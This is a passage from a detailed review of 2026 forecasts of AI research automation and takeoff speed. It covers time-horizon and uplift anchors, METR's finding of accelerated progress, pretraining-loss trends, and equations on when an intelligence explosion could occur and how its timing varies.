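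Changing labour's share relative to compute has little effect, even though automation works entirely through labour, because the two grow at almost the same pace. With inputs at their middle values, the human labour available for each unautomated task grows about 2.8-fold a year in early 2026, partly from hiring and partly because people move to fewer tasks, while compute grows 2.6-fold. Hiring slows sharply in 2029, but by then automation is moving people onto the remaining tasks so fast that labour per task still roughly doubles each year, as does compute. This result depends on a growing supply of chips, which a software intelligence explosion would not have.

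Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That seems too strong, because his own highest value of 1/v gives 2038 for a milestone he treats as easier than full automation. He would have liked to test the model on data from before 2026, but AI automated so little research before 2025 that there was almost nothing to test it on.

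### Two decades from one time-horizon input

Kwa built his model partly because of one parameter in the AI Futures Model, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of METR's time horizon is than the last. He found that changing this parameter alone could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

The effect is this large because it compounds. Suppose the horizon has to double 15 times and the first doubling takes 5.5 months. If every doubling takes equally long, the total is 6.9 years. If each takes 10% less time than the last, the total is 3.6 years, and if each takes 10% more, it is 14.6 years. Nobody can use the first few doublings to tell which curve is right, because after three doublings the faster and slower curves are each less than two months from the constant one. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to ever settle the parameter, and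 he prefers direct estimates of how much AI speeds up research.

Later work on time horizons supports him. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who fits a curve through the flat range could mistake a quirk of the tasks for a lasting acceleration.

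The average doubling time is better established. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a steady doubling time of 4.5 months, a 2.3-fold error in the horizon moves a forecast by only about five months, which is a smaller problem than uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

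### April: faster doublings and earlier dates

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) kept the group's time-horizon method, and its changes make it fairly easy to separate effects on dates from effects on takeoff. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, based on a new version of METR's measurements and three newly tested models. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

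Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Simple arithmetic accounts for most of Kokotajlo's change. Late 2029 is about 3.8 years after the start of 2026, and that wait falls to 2.8 years if it shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or another six months, which moves the date to spring 2028.

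The forecast length of takeoff barely changed, because the median dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier, in step with the coder. Kokotajlo made minor changes to his takeoff inputs, which sped up his predictions slightly. Three months of surprisingly good coding agents had led the forecasters to revise when takeoff might start much more than how long it would last.

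A cruder method from the same group changes both at once. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. Slowing everything after the scenario's publication in April 2025 to that pace lengthens its takeoff from a year to about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At the 75% they estimated by July, the takeoff would last 16 months. The extra length comes entirely from this rescaling, since nobody had yet observed a takeoff and measured its pace.

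### August: new anchors for the coder

By August the AI Futures Project had accepted much of Kwa's objection. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and added two other ways to estimate the effective compute it requires. The one they trust most uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The other extrapolates the leading AI developer's revenue, which had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks.

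A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians for its three inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore double 4.2 times, from 1 to 19. The table changes one input at a time, using other values the AI Futures Project discusses.

| Inputs | Months until the Automated Coder |
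|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Uplift today of 1.04, his rough lower bound | 44 |
| Uplift today of 4, from a survey of Anthropic staff | 13 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift of 32 needed for the coder, as in the full model | 25 |

The choice of endpoint now matters much less than it did when the endpoint was a time horizon, which forecasters disagreed about by factors of a hundred. Today's uplift matters most, but it is hard to measure. Staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, while a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 probably missed developers unwilling to work without AI.

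All three anchors gave similar dates, and the forecasts moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo became a little more confident because he had guessed the inputs before seeing the results. The anchors' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate models, since the same equations for research progress are used to turn each anchor into a date. The forecasters also admit that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland had looked at the simplified results before choosing his uplift inputs.

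The takeoff forecast changed in August for reasons unrelated to the anchors. Until then, developers in the model could benefit from a better algorithm without training a new AI that used it. The forecasters now simulate the training run, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. An unpublished evaluation of research taste had the opposite effect, leading Lifland to raise the speed at which AI's taste improves by about 10% and the advantage of top researchers over median ones from 3.7 times to 4 times.

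These small adjustments matter because the model is close to the threshold between slowing and accelerating progress. With the other medians unchanged, they lower the ratio of each doubling's length to the previous one's from 1.21 to about 1.07 in the December formula for acceleration through taste alone. Progress accelerates when this ratio is below 1. Kokotajlo's higher estimate of how fast taste improves would give about 0.89, and Brendan Halstead's inputs would give 0.92. The three forecasters' results therefore fall on both sides of the threshold, though their taste inputs differ by less than a factor of 1.5.

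Halstead's final forecast depends more visibly on judgement. To allow for AI that speeds up chip production, he capped the time from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. A takeoff of more than five years is therefore impossible in half his simulations, whatever the inputs. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of all simulations, to represent research steps that must happen in sequence. These rules partly determine both tails of his distribution.

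### November: an outcome the model had made unlikely

In early November METR assessed how fast AI was progressing at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on the company's internal version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR estimated more broadly that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

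Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4% even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the group's. With middle values in Kwa's equations, automation makes software progress only about 1.2 times as fast by then. Reaching 1.7 requires nearly the most favourable values of labour's exponent, 1/v and the starting level of automation all at once.

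In response, Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its input distributions but discarded every simulation that didn't match the estimated speed-up. The remaining runs gave a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI for which a company would give up all its human researchers. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates were later, because progress accelerated less steeply in the runs that met both requirements.

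Simpler extrapolations gave later dates. Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending staff members' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

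Filtering is an extreme form of the reweighting that Hart and Gremaud use to test variance shares, since each run gets a weight of one or zero. It works well if the equations are right and the inputs were wrong. If the equations are wrong, the surviving runs may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons, and their forecasts may be no better than those of the discarded runs. The group looked for an explanation of the model's failure but couldn't settle on one.

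Filtering runs for an early speed-up also selects faster takeoffs, because early automation and fast takeoff tend to occur together in the model, partly by assumption. The filter uses no evidence about takeoff itself. The group now puts the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If both that AI and the Superhuman AI Researcher arrive in 2027, they will be less than a year apart.

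Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes more carefully between when AI research will be automated and how fast progress will be afterwards. He treats the assessment as strong evidence that full automation will come soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate. More capable AI has added research labour faster than he expected. The pace of progress also doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps when compute is short. But he finds it more plausible that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace, and a doubling can't test that view because it is still below the cap. He is less confident of an intelligence explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

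The numbers also have a less dramatic explanation. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up then. It doubled in speed in late 2025, which may be the same gain arriving later. Each company would then have had a single doubling, and coding agents would have little to do with either. This explanation covers both companies, and if it is right, the 1.7 used to filter the simulations is much too high.

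### Does faster pretraining mean higher returns?

Evidence of a second acceleration appeared later in November. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reported how well OpenAI's base models, before any reinforcement learning, predict text from the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for 13 models. The logarithm of perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

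If better algorithms caused most of the faster fall, and research input grew far less than seven times as fast, the returns to software research (r) would be well above earlier estimates, and a software intelligence explosion would be more likely.

The break has another plausible cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, along with computing power it had been unable to use. In that case, the gains since February come partly from earlier research. If the faster fall in perplexity lasted nine months, the average rate of decline over those months and the two years before them was less than three times the old trend, and some of that came from larger training runs. An estimate of r that compared the faster fall only with research done in 2026 would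 then be far too high.

Pretraining is also only part of software progress. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in December, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that openly released reasoning models with equally good base models still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a sevenfold change in pretraining gives no information about roughly half of their progress.

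Growing compute also complicates the estimate. Some algorithms help most in large training runs, so a company that keeps enlarging its runs may credit software with gains it couldn't have made on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this to inflate measured returns only slightly, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, before their runs have grown much. He is guessing about the companies' internal practice, and asks them to publish the data that would test his guess.

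## August to October 2026: mathematical results on the timing of an intelligence explosion

Three papers from August to October 2026 describe the feedback between AI and AI research with a few equations that can be solved by hand, whereas even Kwa's simplified model has eight parameters. The papers explain why takeoff durations are so sensitive to the inputs when the returns to software research (r) are close to 1, a value that few estimates rule out. None of them forecasts how long takeoff will last.

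### Fast growth with and without a singularity

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the equation

dA/dt = kA^p,

where A is AI capability and p is the strength of the feedback. (Ord calls the exponent r, but here r already means returns to software research. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, p is above 1 exactly when r is.) If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is a half, capability grows with the square of time. If p is above 1, capability reaches infinity on a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The equation would stop fitting at some point before that date.

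He then replaces kA^p with an arbitrary function f(A). The time needed to rise from one level of A to another is the integral of 1/f(A) between them, and a singularity occurs if this time stays finite however high the upper level is. Some functions make A grow faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. One is A × log A, which could arise if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers.

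The two kinds of growth would be hard to tell apart at first. Suppose software efficiency starts at a growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, and let A be efficiency relative to its starting level. In one case, the growth rate rises in proportion to A^0.39, the exponent implied by the central estimates of Chan and colleagues. In the other, it rises in proportion to 1 + 0.39 × ln A, which gives the same initial acceleration. Software becomes eight times as efficient after 9.2 months in the first case and 9.9 in the second, a difference of less than three weeks. In the first case, it becomes a million times as efficient after 17 months, and efficiency reaches infinity about two days later. In the second, it takes 31 months to become a million times as efficient, and efficiency remains finite at all later times.

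Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. A Monte Carlo analysis that varies p but keeps the power law does not include the second curve, so the spread of its results leaves out this uncertainty.

### How long each round of improvement takes

Real feedback happens in rounds, because someone has to build and deploy an improved AI before it can help with the next improvement. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He proves that a singularity requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time and their gains to add up without limit. The gains don't have to grow from round to round, but the rounds have to get shorter quickly. If they last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total length is infinite, so even enormous gains per round would not produce a singularity.

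Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI doing the research that doubles computer speeds. Each doubling also makes the AI think twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series takes four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the first twenty take 7.75 years.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) obtains a similar result from the growth law for software. It adds a fixed delay before each improvement enlarges the AI workforce, and proves that any delay, however short, prevents a singularity. With Chan and colleagues' central values and a three-month delay, the logarithm of software efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. In a numerical solution of the equation, a millionfold improvement takes about three and a half years,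 compared with 17 months without the delay.

Three months is a realistic length for a large training run, but some improvements, such as better software around a model, need no training run and could help much sooner. Takeoff models should therefore treat the delay before an improvement helps as an input with its own range. The AI Futures Project took a step toward this in August, when it decided to simulate training runs.

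Ord expects the generation time to reach a floor. In that case, growth would speed up as AI took over the research, settle into a much faster exponential, and level off as capability approached its limits. Takeoff could still be short, because if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress even without further acceleration.

Diverting AI researchers to other work, such as safety, would also slow the explosion. In Li and colleagues' model without a delay, permanently diverting half of them makes the explosion take 2.6 times as long. Reducing it to exponential growth would require diverting a rising share of researchers, reaching 47% when software is ten times as good as today and 85% when it is a thousand times as good.

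Ord doesn't estimate f or the generation time, so his results classify takeoffs but don't give dates for them. His single function also combines the effects of any compute shortage and any work that people still do, so it can't show whether a slowdown comes from a lack of chips or from tasks that AI hasn't learned.

### Chance in the timing of discoveries

In the simulations by Davidson and Kwa, each set of inputs gives one result, so the spread in results comes entirely from uncertainty about the inputs. Li and colleagues add a second source of spread by letting improvements arrive at random times.

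Each improvement in their model multiplies software efficiency by 1 + h. The wait for the next one is random, and after n improvements its average length is

w × q^n, with q = (1 + h)^(−ε),

where w is the average first wait and ε is p − 1, or 0.39 with Chan and colleagues' values. The time to the singularity is the sum of infinitely many such waits. Its mean is w/(1 − q), and its standard deviation is √((1 − q)/(1 + q)) times the mean. The paper also gives the full distribution as an exact formula. If every improvement doubles efficiency and the first takes 4.5 months on average, the mean is 19 months and the standard deviation is 37% of that.

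In this model a singularity is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, so randomness affects only its date. The table shows how the date depends on the size of the improvements when software starts at the same average growth rate in each case. The last two columns concern early detection.

| Each improvement raises efficiency by | Mean time to singularity (months) | 5th to 95th percentile (months) | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Average time left by then (months) |
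|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 0.3 |

Good and bad luck largely cancel out when progress consists of many small steps, but if it depends on a few breakthroughs, a long wait for the first one can delay everything.

Uncertainty about r widens the range of possible times to the singularity far more than chance does. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution for r whose 5th and 95th percentiles are about 0.73 and 2.09, taken from one of the estimates that Chan and colleagues cite. They leave out chance and consider only values of r above 1. The median time to the singularity is 17 months, but there is a 15% probability that it takes more than five years and a 7% probability that it takes more than ten. The 5th and 95th percentiles are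 about 5 months and 15 years, a ratio of more than 30. Chance alone gives a ratio of 3.3 when every improvement doubles efficiency. If r is known to be about 1.39, the probability that the singularity takes more than five years is only about 1 in 7,000.

Better evidence about r could therefore narrow a forecast considerably, but it couldn't remove the uncertainty due to luck. Relative to the expected time left, that uncertainty stays the same as the singularity approaches. If each improvement is a doubling, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and there is a 5% chance that the actual time is less than 2.1 times the expected doubling time. Someone who needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time has to start while doublings still take at least 5.6 months on average, so it is already too late at the 4.5 months assumed here.

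### How early an explosion would show

The last two columns of the table come from a test that uses the waits between improvements to distinguish steady exponential progress from acceleration, with a 5% chance of error either way. Evidence builds up quickly because each wait departs further from the steady pattern than the one before. With 1% improvements, an observer can decide after less than seven months, with about ten months left. With doublings, the observer needs more than 17 months on average and has less than two left.

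This is close to a best case, because the observer sees every improvement and knows both the initial rate and how strong any acceleration would be. Li and colleagues suspect that not knowing the initial rate would raise the number of improvements needed by about 60%, though they haven't proved it. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number of observations is enough, because a weak enough acceleration can't be told apart from none. Real observers see papers and product releases, which may be far fewer than the improvements inside a company and may appear much later.

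The model also assumes that AI already does all the research, and it leaves out shortages of compute and data. The size of an improvement largely determines both the spread due to chance and how much warning there is, but no dataset measures it directly. The dates in the table illustrate the mathematics, and the authors say they are not forecasts.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The growth law represents software with a single number, so enough weak researchers can always replace one excellent researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it would mean that a large enough group of first-year students could do better research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He keeps the growth law but separates two effects of better software.

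One effect is efficiency, the amount of work that AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. It rises in proportion to A^η. The other is capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The share left to people falls in proportion to A^(−μ). With σ for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and λ and β for the parallelisation penalty and the growing difficulty of finding ideas, lasting acceleration requires both

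λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1.

The first ratio is the return to efficiency and the second is the return to capability. The lower of the two determines whether progress eventually speeds up or slows down.

Output stays limited if AI improves only in efficiency or only in capability. Greater efficiency adds AI labour, but the tasks left to people still limit output. If AI only becomes more capable, the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. For example, a company with 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 10,000 can never get more than the output of 11,000 by teaching its AI more tasks, because this lets it use its workforce fully but only greater efficiency enlarges that workforce.

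In Tadepalli's Monte Carlo analysis, the return to efficiency exceeds 1 in 56% of draws, the return to capability does in 85%, and both do in 49%. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of draws, so it is the more likely obstacle. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the draws come from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

The central estimate of the return for efficiency, 1.07, depends on how he combined four sources. Their annual growth rates are 1.17 from the falling cost of running AI, and 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 from three studies of training. The study with the lowest rate counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. He gives the first source half the weight and divides the rest equally. Weighting all four equally would lower the return to 0.92, which is below the threshold. Dropping the lowest rate but keeping half the weight on the first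 source would raise it to about 1.24.

His range for efficiency growth also looks too narrow. It reflects the average uncertainty within each source but ignores the disagreement between them, so the bottom of the range is 0.42, more than four times the lowest source's estimate. A wider range would probably raise efficiency growth's share of the variance above the 45% he reports.

The model includes compute only as a fixed stock of chips that run AI researchers, not as a resource for experiments. In the model, people always do some of the research tasks, so it can't represent what happens after full automation, where Li and colleagues begin. An AI with better research taste than any person counts only as more efficient at a task it could already do, so the model leaves out takeoffs driven by taste. Tadepalli also divides one growth rate by another from a different period, because the staff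 data mostly start in late 2022 and the running-cost data in April 2024.

### Duration near the threshold

Under the growth law, the duration increases as r approaches 1. In the next table, software again starts at a growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, β is 1.01, and there is no delay or randomness.

| Returns to software research (r) | Time to a tenfold improvement | Time to a millionfold improvement | Time to infinity |
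|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.4 | 10 months | 16 months | 16 months |
| 1.1 | 13 months | 4 years | 5.4 years |
| 1.01 | 15 months | 7 years | 54 years |
| 1 | 15 months | 7.5 years | never |
| 0.9 | 17 months | 16 years | never |
| 0.8 | 19 months | 41 years | never |

The time to infinity is proportional to 1/(r − 1), so it doubles when the gap between r and the threshold of 1 is halved. The time to a finite level changes smoothly as r crosses 1. The threshold hardly matters for a tenfold improvement, because the feedback has had little time to build up. It matters much more for a millionfold improvement, which takes four times as long when r is 0.9 as when r is 1.1.

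### Whether a variance ranking still means anything

Variance shares are not well defined for the time to infinity if r could lie anywhere around 1. Li and colleagues prove that the probability of waiting longer than t then falls only in proportion to 1/t, even among cases where a singularity is certain. The average wait and its variance are therefore infinite, and variance shares require a finite variance, as *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) notes. A program would still output shares, but they would mostly reflect the few draws closest to the threshold and could change from one set of runs to the next.

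Most takeoff models measure the time between two finite levels, which avoids the infinite variance as long as r has a lower limit. A few very long runs can still dominate the variance. *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024) found this problem in a model that behaves differently on either side of a transition. Near the transition, the variance method ranked one input far above another because fixing the first removed the extreme results. Two methods that compare whole distributions ranked the two inputs in the opposite order.

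Tadepalli avoids long durations by ranking the inputs by their effect on whether an explosion happens. This ranking has a clear meaning, but it ignores the length of takeoff. An r of 0.99 counts as no explosion and an r of 1.01 as an explosion, although a millionfold improvement takes 8 years in the first case and 7 in the second. An r of 1.01 and an r of 2 count as the same outcome, although the improvement takes 7 years in the first case and 6 months in the second.

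A yes-or-no outcome also makes the inputs interact strongly. In Tadepalli's analysis, efficiency growth alone accounts for 45% of the variance and the other five inputs together account for 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs. No draw in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produces an explosion, whatever the other inputs are. Staff growth can change the outcome only when efficiency growth is in a middle range.

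Inputs can be ranked by their effect on the logarithm of the time to reach a finite level. This keeps the information about duration, but the ranking depends on where the range for r lies. Raising r from 1.4 to 2 cuts the time to a millionfold improvement by a factor of 2.5, while raising it from 0.8 to 1.1, a slightly smaller proportional change, cuts that time by a factor of ten. If the initial doubling time were uncertain by a factor of four, it would rank above r in the first case and below it in the second.
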